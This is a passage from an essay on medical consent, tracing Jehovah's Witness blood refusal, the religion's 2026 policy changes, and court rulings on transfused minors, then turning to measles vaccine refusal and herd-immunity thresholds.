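Some researchers have found that Witnesses do better than other patients after heart surgery. In 2012 Gregory Pattakos and colleagues at the Cleveland Clinic compared 322 Witnesses with 322 patients who were similar before surgery but received transfusions. The Witnesses had fewer heart attacks (0.31 per cent against 2.8 per cent) and fewer second operations for bleeding, and they left intensive care sooner. After a year, 95 per cent of the Witnesses were alive, compared with 89 per cent of the others, but after twenty years survival was similar.

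The comparison by Pattakos and colleagues does not show that refusing blood is good for the heart. Surgeons mostly transfuse patients who bleed, so the study compared Witnesses in general with patients whose operations had often gone badly. Witnesses who have surgery may also be unusually good candidates for it, since a surgeon who cannot use blood has good reason to turn away a frail patient or to treat anaemia before operating. *Everyday Cardiac Surgery in Jehovah's Witnesses of Typically Advanced Age*, which compared 32 Witnesses with matched patients, notes that the religion bans smoking and that the Witnesses had somewhat less high blood pressure and fewer past heart attacks, though in so small a group those differences could be due to chance.

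The same problem affects the broader evidence that transfusion does harm. Blood can cause allergic reactions, lung injury and an overloaded circulation. *Outcomes of cardiac surgery in Jehovah's Witness patients*, a review, cites a study in which transfused patients had a 70 per cent higher death rate over five years, after the researchers adjusted for age and other illnesses. But researchers can adjust only for recorded differences, and the patients who received blood were probably sicker in ways that nobody recorded.

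Randomised trials avoid this difficulty. Carson later led one in more than 2,000 patients with hip fractures. Doctors transfused one group when haemoglobin fell below 10, and the other only when it fell below 8 or symptoms appeared. The second group did no worse. So much of the blood that hospitals once gave was unnecessary, but this is far from showing that a patient at 4.7 can do without it.

Operating on Witnesses taught surgeons how much blood they could save. In 1977 Denton Cooley's team in Houston reported on 542 heart and major blood vessel operations on Witnesses, some of them babies. About 9 per cent died within 30 days, three of them directly from blood loss. *Outcomes in cardiac surgery in 500 consecutive Jehovah's Witness patients*, which covers 1991 to 2012, reports only four deaths within 30 days. The operations differed and surgery improved for everyone in between, so blood-saving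 methods don't account for the whole difference.

The methods are fairly simple. Weeks before surgery, doctors treat anaemia with iron and erythropoietin, a hormone that makes the bone marrow produce red cells. During the operation, surgeons seal small vessels as they go, give drugs that keep clots from breaking down, and use a machine that collects lost blood, washes it and returns it to the patient. Afterwards, nurses take smaller blood samples.

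Hospitals now use these methods for people who have no objection to blood. The centre described in *Outcomes from cardiac surgery in Jehovah's witness patients* adopted a restrictive transfusion policy for all its patients. Only 17 of the 62 non-Witness patients in its comparison group received red cells. Eight of those 17 received a single unit, and the surgeons suspected that some of them had not needed it.

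If courts had allowed doctors to transfuse every Witness in the 1960s, surgeons would have had less reason to learn any of this. Premise 3 leaves out this benefit of respecting refusals. The benefit is a weaker argument when applied to a superintelligence, which should not need patients to refuse a treatment before it looks for a better one. The risk of refusing a treatment also depends partly on the alternatives available, so a Witness who refused blood in 2012 was taking a smaller risk than one who refused it in 1965.

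### How the teaching changed

The ban on transfusion dates from 1945, according to *Jehovah's Witness patients presenting with ruptured ectopic pregnancies*, a medical case report. In 1961 the leadership made accepting blood grounds for expulsion. Over the following decades it made a series of exceptions. It allowed kidney dialysis, because the machine returns the patient's blood without storing it. It also allowed some fractions, the smaller products that laboratories extract from blood's primary components, such as albumin from plasma. In 2000 the leadership left fractions of all four primary components to each member's conscience. A Witness could then accept haemoglobin extracted from donated red cells but not the red cells themselves.

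The rule on a patient's own blood stayed strict for longer. In the same year the organisation's magazine, *The Watchtower*, told members that storing their own blood for transfusion conflicted with God's law. On 20 March 2026 the Governing Body, the small group that leads the religion from New York State, reversed this. One of its members, Gerrit Lösch, announced that each Christian must decide whether to let doctors remove, store and return his own blood, since the Bible does not comment on this. AP's *Jehovah's Witnesses ease policy on transfusions* reports that Lösch did not explain what prompted the change, which the leaders called a "clarification".

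AABB's *Jehovah's Witnesses to Permit Autologous Blood Transfusion* (2026), a notice from an association of blood banks, stressed that the ban on other people's blood remained. Staff collect a patient's own blood between six weeks and five days before an operation, so it helps only when the operation is planned. Giving the blood can also leave the patient anaemic. Stored blood could not have helped Malette after her car crash. Former members asked why the same reasoning did not apply to donors' blood, which the Bible does not mention either.

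Six months later the leaders accepted most of that argument. Jehovah's Witnesses' *Each Witness Now Decides Whether to Accept or Donate Main Blood Components*, a press release of 18 September 2026, announced that members may decide, as a matter of personal conscience, whether to accept red cells, white cells, plasma or platelets from another person. Members may also donate blood if the purpose is to supply components or fractions. The religion still forbids transfusions of whole blood.

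The remaining ban on whole blood will make little difference in most hospitals. O'Sullivan (2026), in *Why Jehovah's Witnesses Said No to Transfusions (And What Just Changed)*, explains that laboratories almost always separate donated blood in a centrifuge, and doctors give each patient the part they need. Mehta (2026), in *Jehovah's Witnesses just gutted their deadly blood transfusion policy*, a newsletter critical of the religion, concludes that the leaders have in effect permitted nearly every kind of transfusion patients normally receive. A Witness who is bleeding to death may now accept red cells, plasma and platelets from three separate bags, in roughly the proportions found in the body, but may not accept a single bag of whole blood.

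The exception matters more in poorer countries, where many hospitals transfuse whole blood because they lack the equipment to separate it. Some ambulance crews and military surgeons also prefer whole blood for severe injuries. There are over nine million Witnesses in more than 200 countries and territories, and some will still die because of what remains of the rule.

### Shunning and the private choice

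In the years up to September 2026, the organisation treated a baptised Witness who knowingly accepted red cells as having left the religion by her own act. Other members, including friends and relatives, could then shun her. A patient deciding whether to accept blood might therefore have been weighing her life against her marriage or her children's company.

Osamu Muramoto, a neurologist, argued in articles in the *Journal of Medical Ethics* in 1998 and 1999 that this pressure undermined the autonomy doctors thought they were respecting. One of his proposals was a "don't ask, don't tell" policy. The organisation could keep its doctrine but would stop asking members about their medical treatment or requiring them to report it, so patients could decide without fear of punishment. Spokesmen for the organisation replied that Witnesses refuse blood out of obedience to scripture and their own conscience.

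Lee Elder, a Witness who founded a group of members seeking reform, answered them in the same journal in 2000. Elder said that the policy had no basis in the Bible and that not every Witness who carried a refusal card believed in it, and asked doctors to guarantee secrecy to those who wanted blood. *Free and informed choice in medical treatment* (2009), a letter about the Dutch study of maternal deaths, made a similar point by comparing Witnesses with Catholics, who do not all agree with the Vatican.

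Some evidence suggests that patients departed from official teaching when a hospital asked them individually. In 2004 Cynthia Gyamfi and Richard Berkowitz reviewed forms recording the wishes of 61 pregnant Witnesses at a New York hospital. Most would accept blood or some blood product. They may have accepted only fractions that the leaders already allowed, so we can't conclude that most were willing to break the rule. Still, the forms show that a doctor could not predict a patient's answer from her religion.

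The English courts dealt with family pressure in Re T, where a woman refused blood under her mother's influence. T, who was not a Witness herself, was 20 years old and 34 weeks pregnant when she went into hospital after a car accident. She first refused blood after spending time alone with her mother, and refused again before an emergency caesarean. The baby was stillborn, and T was soon unconscious on a ventilator.

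The court set her refusal aside, but Lord Donaldson said a family may argue strongly with a patient, so long as the decision is still hers at the end. The judge has to ask whether she means what she says or is only saying it to satisfy someone else or for a quiet life. How far pain, tiredness or drugs have weakened her will matters especially, as does her relationship with the person persuading her. A parent's influence can be very strong, and so can an appeal to religion.

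Shunning doesn't fit this test neatly. T was ill and had her mother at her bedside, whereas a healthy Witness who signs a refusal at home may know exactly what the congregation will do if she accepts blood, and may think it right. Adults often keep rules because they want to stay in a group. We don't call a monk's vow of celibacy involuntary just because he would have to leave the monastery if he broke it, though he wouldn't usually lose his parents too. A more useful question is whether the patient would still refuse if she were certain that nobody would find out. The threat explains her refusal only if she would accept blood in secret, in which case she wants the treatment and is afraid of what other people will do to her.

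Offering confidential treatment answers that question without overruling anyone. The organisation has moved in this direction. AJWRB's *Jehovah's Witness Blood Policy 2026* (2026), published by the reform group that Elder founded, reports that congregations should no longer be involved in decisions about blood components. Under the new guidance, members also usually need not discuss their medical decisions with anyone except the agents named on their directives. Muramoto proposed something close to this 27 years earlier. AJWRB still advises doctors to speak to Witness patients alone, because relatives' attitudes may change more slowly than the rule.

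### Whether doctors should argue with a patient's faith

Suppose a Witness has spoken to the doctor in private, fears nobody, and still refuses blood because she believes God forbids it. Julian Savulescu and Richard Momeyer argued in 1997, again in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, that the doctor still owes her some help in thinking about the facts, as well as the facts themselves. They reasoned that consent has to be informed because people need true beliefs about their situation to get what they value, and information helps them form such beliefs. But information achieves little if the patient reasons badly about it.

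Savulescu and Momeyer used Witnesses as one of their main examples. They considered the refusal of blood irrational because it rested on a poorly supported reading of biblical passages about eating. They accepted that a person may autonomously choose something irrational, such as a risk she knows is foolish, but held that even this choice should rest on rational beliefs. They wanted doctors to challenge a Witness's belief through discussion, but did not recommend forcing blood on someone who remained unconvinced. Muramoto similarly suggested that the doctor raise questions about the doctrine in a confidential meeting and then honour the patient's decision.

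The usual reply is that faith is not a factual error. A surgeon could have shown B why he was wrong about his foot, but no medical test can show what God wants. In a 2012 reply to Savulescu and Momeyer, Gregory Bock examined the scriptural reasons Witnesses give and denied that their beliefs were irrational. A Witness who accepts her congregation's reading of a difficult text is relying on others, as most believers do and as most unbelievers do about physics. Another worry is practical, since a surgeon has no training in theology and a woman who is losing blood is in a poor position to debate the person who may be about to operate on her.

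The reply works against a doctor who sets out to refute a religion, but it does not rule out all discussion of religion, because a patient's faith can depend on facts about what her church teaches. On 20 September 2026, AJWRB found pages for clinicians on the Witnesses' website that still listed red cells, plasma and platelets among the treatments members refuse. A patient who believed those pages would be mistaken about her church's current teaching. Her doctor should tell her about the announcement, just as he would tell her about a new drug, and he can do so without taking a view on whether the Governing Body is right.

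Savulescu and Momeyer's argument also looks stronger after the 2026 change when applied to Witnesses who refused red cells because they trusted the Governing Body to tell them what Acts required. The Governing Body now holds that the Bible does not settle the matter, so by the standard those members themselves accepted, their reason for refusing was not good enough. Other Witnesses refused because they had studied Acts and reached their own conclusion, and the announcement gives them no reason to change it.

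### Earlier refusals after the change

LADbible's *Jehovah's Witnesses make major religious U-turn* (2026) reports that Isaac Valdez, 26, refused transfusions that could have saved his life and died less than a month before the September announcement. AJWRB tells of a congregation elder who planned an operation months in advance. He had ample time to store his own blood, but the rules then forbade it. He bled internally and died on the third day after surgery. His friend William, who tells the story, welcomes the new policy but asks what it means for people who obeyed the old one. Nobody can say whether stored blood would have saved the elder, or whether Valdez would have accepted red cells in October.

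The change also creates a problem for patients who are still alive. Many Witnesses carry directives, written under the old rules, that refuse all four primary components. Suppose one of them arrives at a hospital unconscious in 2027 with a card signed in 2023. Under the test in *Pindo Mulla*, her refusal binds the doctors only if it is still her position, and they might reasonably wonder whether it is. AJWRB, which has campaigned against the blood policy for decades, nevertheless says that doctors should not disregard an old directive merely because the teaching has changed. They should look at its wording and date and at any later evidence of what she wanted. That seems right, since a Witness who is now allowed to accept red cells may still refuse them. But a card that gives the Governing Body's teaching as its reason is weaker evidence of her wishes than it was before September. A patient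 who would now accept red cells may die because she forgot to update her card, so Witnesses who can still speak for themselves should write new directives.

One explanation for the 2026 change is that the earlier refusals were never fully the patients' own decisions. A Witness who would have refused red cells on 17 September and accepted them on the 19th would have done so because her leaders had changed their minds, not because her values had changed or she had learned anything new about medicine. Until then, the leaders had backed their view with the threat of shunning. If there were many patients like her, courts that praised individual conscience were partly protecting the leaders' authority.

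That explanation is weak for the many Witnesses who trusted the Governing Body, because a refusal based on trust can still be voluntary. A patient who takes a drug on her doctor's advice, and stops when the doctor changes the advice, has made her own decision both times, even though she trusted someone who turned out to be wrong. The explanation is far stronger for members who had stopped believing the doctrine and refused blood only because the shunning rule would have separated them from their families. Nobody knows how many of these members there were.

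Another explanation, which supports opt-in-only help, is that communities revise harmful teachings themselves if outsiders leave them free to do so. Bioethics Today's *The End of an Absolute* (2026) describes the change as a move from a centrally imposed ban to something much closer to individual autonomy. No court ordered the change, and reform-minded members had pressed for it since the 1990s. If states had spent those decades forcing transfusions on adult Witnesses, the leaders might have defended the doctrine more fiercely, as persecuted groups often do.

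But outsiders did put pressure on the Witnesses. Former members publicised deaths, doctors published criticism, and in 1998 the organisation obtained legal recognition in Bulgaria through a settlement stating that members there could decide about blood without any sanction. Lösch gave no reason for the March decision beyond the Bible's silence, so we can't know how much this pressure influenced it. The revision also took 81 years. Amodei's prediction that refusals will mostly fade may be correct, but that won't help people who die in the meantime, and one community's change does not show that others will follow.

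Figures on what Witnesses now choose would make both explanations easier to judge, but hospitals have not yet published any. The leaders have not encouraged members to accept components. According to Jamaica Gleaner's *Jehovah's Witnesses allow blood-derived products* (2026), the organisation's spokesman, Paul Gillies, told AP that members should pray and study the Bible before deciding, because blood represents life. Some members will certainly keep refusing. A commenter on AJWRB's page recalled explaining to a Witness relative, after the leaders permitted fractions, that the new rule was inconsistent. The relative agreed and said his family would refuse fractions too.

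## Children and teenagers from Jehovah's Witness families

Judges have been far less willing to let a Witness parent refuse blood for a child than to let an adult Witness refuse it for herself, because the parent is risking someone else's life. They apply a principle from a case about selling magazines.

### From street preaching to transfusion

On the evening of 18 December 1941, Sarah Prince, a Witness in Brockton, Massachusetts, was about to go out preaching when the children in her care asked to come too. She said no, they cried, and she gave in. One of them, her nine-year-old niece Betty Simmons, stood near a street corner about twenty feet from Prince and held up copies of two Witness magazines, but nobody took one. A school attendance officer who had warned Prince before found the two of them there. The state prosecuted Prince under a child labour law that barred girls under 18 from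 selling magazines in the street.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Prince v. Massachusetts* (1944) upheld her convictions. Justice Rutledge accepted that no state could have banned an adult from doing what Betty did. But he relied on parens patriae, the state's power to protect people who cannot protect themselves, above all children. States could already use this power to make children go to school and limit their work, whatever their parents believed. Rutledge wrote that religious freedom does not allow parents to expose a child "to ill health or death", and that although parents may be free to become martyrs themselves, they may not make martyrs of their children before the children are old enough to choose.

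Rutledge said that the ruling did not extend beyond the facts of the case, which did not involve illness. Justice Murphy, dissenting, thought a state should have to prove a grave and immediate danger before it restricted a child's religion, and he saw none in a girl offering magazines beside her aunt. He had a point about Betty, but a child who is bleeding to death easily meets his standard, so the principle was easier to justify in hospitals than in her case. In 1968 the Supreme Court upheld a ruling that allowed judges in Washington State to order transfusions for Witness children, and it cited only *Prince* as authority.

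In 1990, a 15-year-old Witness in England and his parents all refused a transfusion that he probably needed to survive. Mr Justice Ward authorised it, saying that a court should be very slow "to allow an infant to martyr himself" (in law, an infant is anyone under age). This went further than Rutledge's concern about parents who sacrifice a child, because Ward overruled the patient as well as the parents.

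### Child A: a capable 14-year-old

Lady Tait's *In the Petition of A Scottish Health Board* (2025) concerns a 14-year-old Witness, Child A, who was about to have a medical procedure. She refused all four primary blood components, even in an emergency, but accepted fractions, as her religion allowed. Under a Scottish Act of 1991, a child under 16 has legal capacity to consent to a treatment if an attending doctor thinks the child can understand its nature and possible consequences. Child A's doctors thought she could, and Tait held that capacity to consent includes capacity to refuse. The health board had nevertheless asked for permission to transfuse her if she would otherwise suffer serious harm during the procedure or in the 14 days after it.

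No Scottish judge had published a decision about a capable child under 16, so Tait turned to a 2021 judgment of the English Court of Appeal about two Witnesses known as E and F. According to Granet (2021), in *Jehovah's Witnesses and blood transfusions for 16- and 17-year-olds*, E was 16 years and 8 months old and F was 17 years and 5 months. The law firm Mills & Reeve reports that the judges refused even to start from a strong presumption in favour of the patient's decision. They told courts to take three steps:

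1. Establish the facts, including how likely the danger is and how bad it would be.
2. Decide whether the court needs to rule now or can wait.
3. Assess the young person's best interests, weighing the preservation of life against personal autonomy.

Tait adopted these steps because Scots law also puts the child's best interests first. Child A would certainly lose some blood but was very unlikely to need a transfusion. If she did need one and went without, she could die or suffer brain damage. The court had to rule in advance because a haemorrhage would probably leave no time for a hearing.

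For the third step, Tait had a report from a curator ad litem, whom the court had appointed to look into the girl's interests. The curator found her mature, confident and articulate, and noted that she had researched the subject thoroughly. But the curator concluded that the risk of death or serious harm outweighed her views. Child A expected the court to agree. She said she would accept its order as long as the doctors used blood only as a last resort. Tait was satisfied that they would, and on 4 December 2025 she gave them permission.

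It is hard to see how a capable 14-year-old could ever win under this reasoning, because if a very small chance of needing blood outweighs her refusal, a larger chance will outweigh it more easily. In the newsletter *Mental Capacity Report* (Ruck Keene, Butler-Cole and colleagues, 2026), the Scottish lawyer Adrian Ward compares Child A's position to that of adults with mental disorders when the law still presumed them incapable, whatever their actual abilities. He also asks what evidence would justify a different answer for a girl of 17 or 19.

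By contrast, Hilary Steele, a solicitor writing in the same issue, thinks Scotland protects 16-year-olds too little. A capable patient of 16 can generally refuse treatment there as an adult can, while in England a court can overrule a patient's refusal until she is 18. Steele knows of no evidence that Scottish 16-year-olds are more capable than English ones.

### Three children whose parents refused

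Lord Braid's *In the Petitions of Greater Glasgow Health Board* (2026) explains three orders for children who could not decide for themselves. The first concerned a 13-year-old boy with an aggressive brain cancer and severe non-verbal autism. His parents, both Witnesses, wavered over radiotherapy and chemotherapy but firmly refused blood. The treatment was likely to make him anaemic, so he might well need a transfusion.

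The second was a three-year-old Witness boy who needed an operation on a blocked kidney and also had sickle cell disease, an inherited disorder of the red cells. During two earlier infections his haemoglobin had fallen below 6 grams per decilitre, and he had recovered both times without a transfusion. His doctors then used drugs to raise his haemoglobin to 10.7 before surgery. They wanted permission to give blood if he bled badly or had a sickle cell crisis afterwards.

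Braid granted both orders in the narrowest terms he could. Neither couple had opposed the hospital, and he noticed "at least a hint" that they expected the court to consent so that their sons would not die. Such parents refuse because their religion requires it, but they may be relieved when someone else consents.

The third child's parents did fight the case, for non-religious reasons. On 19 May 2026 the family dog bit their ten-year-old daughter and broke her wrist, which surgeons repaired. She had never been vaccinated, so the doctors wanted to give her a tetanus vaccine and an injection of antibodies for immediate protection. Her parents said that the dog had not been near manure, that iodine would have killed any bacteria, and that her way of life might have made her immune. They feared the vaccine could harm her, and they asked for more time.

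Braid could not give the parents more time, because the girl needed the injections within four days of the bite and three had passed. He asked how likely she was to develop tetanus and how much harm it would do. Nobody could put a figure on the likelihood, partly because most people in Britain are vaccinated. The parents had no scientific evidence that she was immune, and the doctors had told the court that a single spore can cause the disease. Braid concluded that the risk was more than negligible. He had little doubt about the harm, since tetanus kills about one patient in ten even with medical care. Serious side effects from the injections were highly unlikely. He ordered both injections that day and told the parents to take her to hospital.

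He found the parents reasonable and articulate, and did not treat them as neglectful. The court had delayed the hearing by a day so that they could take part. He compared the court to "a third parent", whose consent is enough when the other two refuse, just as one parent's consent can be enough when the other objects. He also saw no reason to use a child protection order, which would have meant removing a child from a loving home to give her an injection.

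The hospital had asked for two more vaccine doses at monthly intervals. When the curator questioned the doctor, he admitted that the doses had nothing to do with the bite and were meant to bring the girl into the routine childhood programme. The hospital dropped the request. Braid agreed with the curator that the court's power covers urgent situations, not everything doctors think best for a child. Without the further doses the girl would soon lose her protection, so another bite could bring the same family back to court.

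### Three older patients

In March 2024 a hospital in Plymouth asked the High Court in London for permission to transfuse J, an apprentice electrician aged 17 years and 7 months. Cobb (2024) refused permission in *Re J*. A blockage had reduced the left kidney's share of J's kidney function from the normal 50 per cent to 19 per cent. J wanted the operation and would accept a machine that returned his own blood, but not a transfusion. His surgeon had performed more than 190 similar operations and could not recall transfusing anyone. A second surgeon thought it "extraordinarily unlikely" that J would need blood, but did not want to watch a child die when he could do something about it.

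The hospital's lawyer argued that judges have a duty to step in when a refusal could have irreparable consequences. Mr Justice Cobb replied that this could not apply to every risk of death, however small, because the court would then be ignoring the rest of the young person's welfare. J understood the danger, and Cobb was satisfied that J's parents had not influenced him. J had recently supported a school friend who died. He said that he would feel "violated" and "tormented" if he woke to find that he had received blood, and Cobb accepted that feeling this way would spoil the life the blood had saved. No court could have interfered if the operation had taken place six months later, but J might have lost the kidney by waiting that long.

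Cobb called the decision extremely finely balanced and held that following J's refusal was in his best interests. The operation succeeded, and J had no complications in the following ten days. Given the odds, he would very probably have recovered whichever way Cobb decided, so the outcome doesn't show that the ruling was right. But the ruling let J go under the anaesthetic without fearing that he would be given someone else's blood.

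J and Child A faced similar odds, and their judges followed the same three steps but reached opposite decisions. J was three years older. He also expected lasting distress, while Child A was prepared to accept the court's order, and that difference may have mattered as much as age.

*A.C. v. Manitoba (Director of Child and Family Services)*, decided by the Supreme Court of Canada in 2009, concerned A.C., a Witness aged 14 years and 10 months who was bleeding internally from Crohn's disease, a chronic inflammation of the gut. She had signed an advance directive refusing blood some months earlier, but a judge ordered transfusions. Manitoba law presumed that patients aged 16 and over who understood the consequences should decide for themselves, but made no such presumption for younger patients. A.C. argued that this was unconstitutional.

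She lost, but Justice Abella, writing for four of the seven judges, read the law in a way that gave teenagers more say. A judge must still decide what is in a younger patient's best interests, but must give her views more weight as her maturity increases. The graver the likely result of her refusal, the more closely the judge must examine that maturity. The judge should ask whether her views are stable and reflect her deepest values, how her family and community affect her independence, and whether illness has impaired her judgment. Teachers and doctors who know her may have useful evidence. If the judge is persuaded that she is mature enough, the judge ought to respect her views.

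A 16-year-old girl in an Irish case from February 2026 was less certain. The Irish Times' *Pregnant girl (16) can be given treatment despite religious objection* reports that she was close to giving birth and refused blood for herself, with her Witness parents' support, but would allow it for her baby. She had chosen not to be baptised yet. She told her court-appointed guardian that it would be easier if someone else made the decision, though she would still feel guilty. Judge Mark Heslin inferred that an order would relieve her of a burden, and he permitted transfusion as a last resort.

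The judge also relied on medical evidence that the girl could not properly weigh the information. Her doctor thought religious belief had "clouded" her judgment, but that test of capacity is a poor one because most adult Witnesses would fail it too. The doctor also said, more persuasively, that she seemed to overestimate the alternatives to transfusion, which might not be available or enough to save her. A patient who refuses blood because she thinks a machine will save her has misunderstood her situation, whatever her religion.

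### Whether a test of maturity is empty

Justice Binnie, the only dissenter in A.C.'s case, thought there was no point in asking whether a teenager is mature if a judge could overrule her either way. He argued that the state may decide for children because they usually lack maturity, so it loses that justification once a girl proves she is mature. Three psychiatrists had found A.C. capable, and the judge who ordered the transfusions had accepted their opinion. University Hospital Southampton's *overruling the capacitous refusal of blood*, a legal update for hospital staff, acknowledges that it is a paradox to grant young people capacity and then deny them the right to refuse life-saving treatment.

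Abella answered that nobody can identify maturity with certainty. A clever 14-year-old may reason well and still not be independent. Abella cited a study in which London schoolchildren aged 8 to 15 were more likely to agree with their parents about surgery than about films or friends. She also cited two legal scholars who point out that a 14-year-old in a deeply religious home depends on her family and has had little chance to see beyond it. These are good reasons to examine a teenager's refusal carefully, but they don't explain why a court should overrule a teenager it finds mature and independent. Abella herself said that it should not. The English judge Sir James Munby nevertheless later read her judgment as leaving the final decision to the court.

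A better reply is that keeping a teenager alive preserves her power to choose later. Lord Justice Nolan said in a 1992 case that adults may do as they like with their lives, but that courts must try to ensure that children survive to adulthood. The legal scholar John Eekelaar, whom Abella quoted, suggested that it may be better to restrain everyone up to a fixed age than to let some suffer harm that their older selves would have wanted prevented. A girl transfused against her will at 14 can refuse a transfusion at 18. The boy in Ward's case did refuse once he was an adult, and he died. A religion's rules can also change. Ten months after Tait's order, the Witnesses' leaders left the choice about red cells to each member, and Child A could not have benefited from that if she had bled to death at 14.

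But staying alive also preserves the later choices of a 40-year-old, and courts let her refuse treatment. The case for overruling young patients therefore has to rest on how they differ from adults. They still depend on their parents, their convictions are less settled, and the power to overrule them will end on a known date. Even these differences don't quite justify setting the limit at 18. Steele points out that the Scottish Sentencing Council accepts evidence that people go on maturing into their mid-twenties, and Granet concedes that the line can seem arbitrary when a patient is days away from it. With a fixed age, every young person at least knows when others will have to stop overruling her.

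The reply is convincing when one transfusion would save a child who is years from adulthood. It is weaker for someone like J, who had only months to wait and ran a very small risk, and for patients with a chronic illness. The 15-year-old in Munby's case had sickle cell disease with repeated crises, so doctors might have to override her refusals repeatedly before she came of age.

The maturity test does have some effect. J won his case because of it, and respect for Child A's views made transfusion a last resort. But none of the young people in these cases won the right to refuse blood they would probably need to survive.

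### What a parent's refusal can block

Under opt-in-only help, a superintelligence may treat a child if someone entitled to decide for her agrees. These cases suggest that parents should usually decide, even when doctors think they are wrong. If their refusal exposes the child to a real risk of death or grave and irreversible harm, a court may consent in their place. As the child grows up, her own views count for more, until the decision becomes hers at 16 or 18.

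On this model, a superintelligence could cure a dying child against her parents' wishes without breaking its consent rule, provided a court authorised the treatment. Tait noted that a court's authorisation has the same legal effect as a parent's consent, so someone entitled to decide would have consented. The objection that the rule allows avoidable suffering is most persuasive when a child would die for her parents' beliefs, and letting courts authorise treatment would prevent most of those deaths.

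The provision could also defeat the rule, because a superintelligence that could appoint itself the third parent would be consenting to its own offers. The Scottish hospitals had to persuade a judge, and an independent curator discovered that two of the vaccine doses had nothing to do with the dog bite. A superintelligence that wanted to treat a child over her parents' objections should likewise have to convince someone else, who should have access to advice from other sources.

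Parents could still refuse a great deal. Suppose a superintelligence offers a ten-year-old an injection that would prevent arthritis in middle age. It isn't urgent, so on Braid's view no court should impose it. If the injection works equally well at 18, she loses little by waiting and can then accept it herself. If it works only before puberty, her parents' refusal is permanent, although she is the one who will have the arthritis. Deaf parents who decline a cochlear implant for a deaf child raise the same difficulty, since the child's life is not at risk but an implant works best early.

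On the other hand, a superintelligence might make some overrides unnecessary. Tait ruled in advance because nobody could have arranged a hearing during a haemorrhage. If a system could put the full facts before a judge within seconds, the court might wait until a patient needed blood. The judge would still need time to think, and the surgeons would lose the certainty Tait wanted them to have beforehand. But most patients with odds like Child A's would never need blood, so no court would have to overrule them.

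## Vaccine refusal and the protection of other people

The Scottish girl whose parents refused a tetanus injection after a dog bite was no danger to anyone else, because tetanus does not pass from person to person. Most of the diseases that children are vaccinated against do. A man who refuses a measles vaccine may catch measles and give it to a baby too young to be vaccinated, or to a child who cannot safely be vaccinated during chemotherapy. The baby and the child refused nothing, so Mill's harm principle would let a state coerce the man. It would not let a state coerce a Jehovah's Witness who refuses blood, because she risks only her own life.

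Measles is unusually contagious. *Ongoing Measles Transmission in the United States* (2026), an advisory from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, says that one patient can infect nine out of ten unprotected people nearby, and that the virus can stay in the air for two hours after the patient leaves the room. Patients are contagious from four days before the rash appears. Someone who refuses the vaccine and plans to stay home if he gets measles may therefore infect several people before he knows he has it.

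### How many refusals a population can absorb

Epidemiologists measure how easily a disease spreads by its basic reproduction number, R0, the average number of people one patient infects when nobody is immune. Suppose that a fraction p of the population is immune and that everyone mixes evenly. A fraction p of the infections that would have happened now do not, so each patient infects R0 × (1 − p) others on average. An outbreak dies out when that number is below 1, which requires

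p > 1 − 1/R0

Vaccines do not work in everyone. If a vaccine protects a fraction E of the people who receive it, vaccinating a fraction c of the population makes only c × E of them immune. The coverage needed to stop the spread is therefore

c > (1 − 1/R0) / E

Textbooks usually put R0 for measles between 12 and 18, but Fiona Guerra and colleagues reviewed the published estimates in 2017 and found many outside that range. According to the CDC (2026), two doses of the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine are 97 per cent effective against measles.

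| R0 | Immunity needed | Two-dose coverage needed | Share who can go without |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 91.7% | 94.5% | 5.5% |
| 15 | 93.3% | 96.2% | 3.8% |
| 18 | 94.4% | 97.4% | 2.6% |

These results are close to the 95 per cent target that health agencies use. A single dose is 93 per cent effective. If R0 is 15, the required coverage with one dose is slightly above 100 per cent, so giving each person one dose would not stop measles even if nobody refused.

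The margin in the last column also has to cover people who are unvaccinated for reasons other than refusal. Babies under one, who normally wait until their first birthday for the measles vaccine, are about 1 per cent of the American population, and patients with weakened immune systems use up more of the margin. That leaves room for perhaps two or three refusers in every hundred people, or fewer if R0 is near 18. Smallpox, with an R0 of about 5 and a vaccine that worked in 95 per cent of people, could have been stopped with 84 per cent coverage.

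People do not mix evenly, and refusers tend to live near one another. Imagine ten schools of 100 children each, where 95 per cent of the children have had both doses and R0 is 12. If the 50 unvaccinated children are spread evenly across the schools, each case leads to 0.94 others on average and an outbreak fades. If all 50 attend the same school, each case there leads to about six.

A small national decline can also matter. Parkinson (2026) reports in *Measles Update* that two-dose coverage among American children starting school fell from 95.2 per cent in 2019–20 to 92.4 per cent in 2025–26. In a population with only that protection and an R0 of 12, the number infected by each case would have risen from 0.92 to 1.24, enough for an outbreak to grow rather than shrink.

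One refusal hardly changes any of these numbers, which makes it harder to say what the refuser has done wrong. The philosopher Jessica Flanigan, in *A Defense of Compulsory Vaccination* (2014), compares him to someone who fires a gun into the air at a celebration. The bullet will probably hit nobody, but the police are still justified in stopping him. The comparison is inexact because the man with the gun creates a danger, while the refuser leaves his body as it was and harms someone only if he first catches the disease. Jason Brennan, a libertarian philosopher, argued in 2018 that people have a duty not to take part in a group that collectively imposes an unjust risk, even if their own share is small. That seems a better description of vaccine refusal, and it implies that the duty is stronger in a town with 90 per cent coverage than in one with 99.

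### Measles in 2025 and 2026

The United States had 285 confirmed measles cases in 2024 and 2,289 in 2025. By 3 December 2026 it had 6,943 for the year, the most since 1991, and nearly two thirds of them came after early August. By then 775 patients had gone to hospital and 12 had died, according to CDC figures reported in Xinhua's *U.S. reports nearly 7,000 measles cases in 2026* (2026). Three people died in 2025, two unvaccinated schoolchildren in Texas and an unvaccinated adult in New Mexico, according to Good Morning America (2026).

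State health departments count at least 15 measles deaths in 2026, nine of them in Pennsylvania. The total may change because officials have not yet agreed on how to define a measles death. One of the dead was a baby in Wisconsin with congenital measles, which passes from mother to child during pregnancy. Doctors do not give the MMR vaccine to pregnant women, so a woman who is not immune when she becomes pregnant depends on the people around her not to infect her.

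About 97 per cent of the 2026 cases were in people who were unvaccinated or whose vaccination status was unknown, but not all of them had refused the vaccine. According to the CDC, states call a patient unvaccinated if the state registry holds no record of a dose, and unknown if the information is missing. The 97 per cent therefore includes babies too young for the vaccine, adults whose records have been lost, and people who never got round to being vaccinated. Adults made up 42 per cent of cases in 2026, up from 29 per cent the year before. Refusal must account for a large part of the total, since one outbreak that began in April in a close-knit community has reached 24 states, but nobody has published a count of refusals.

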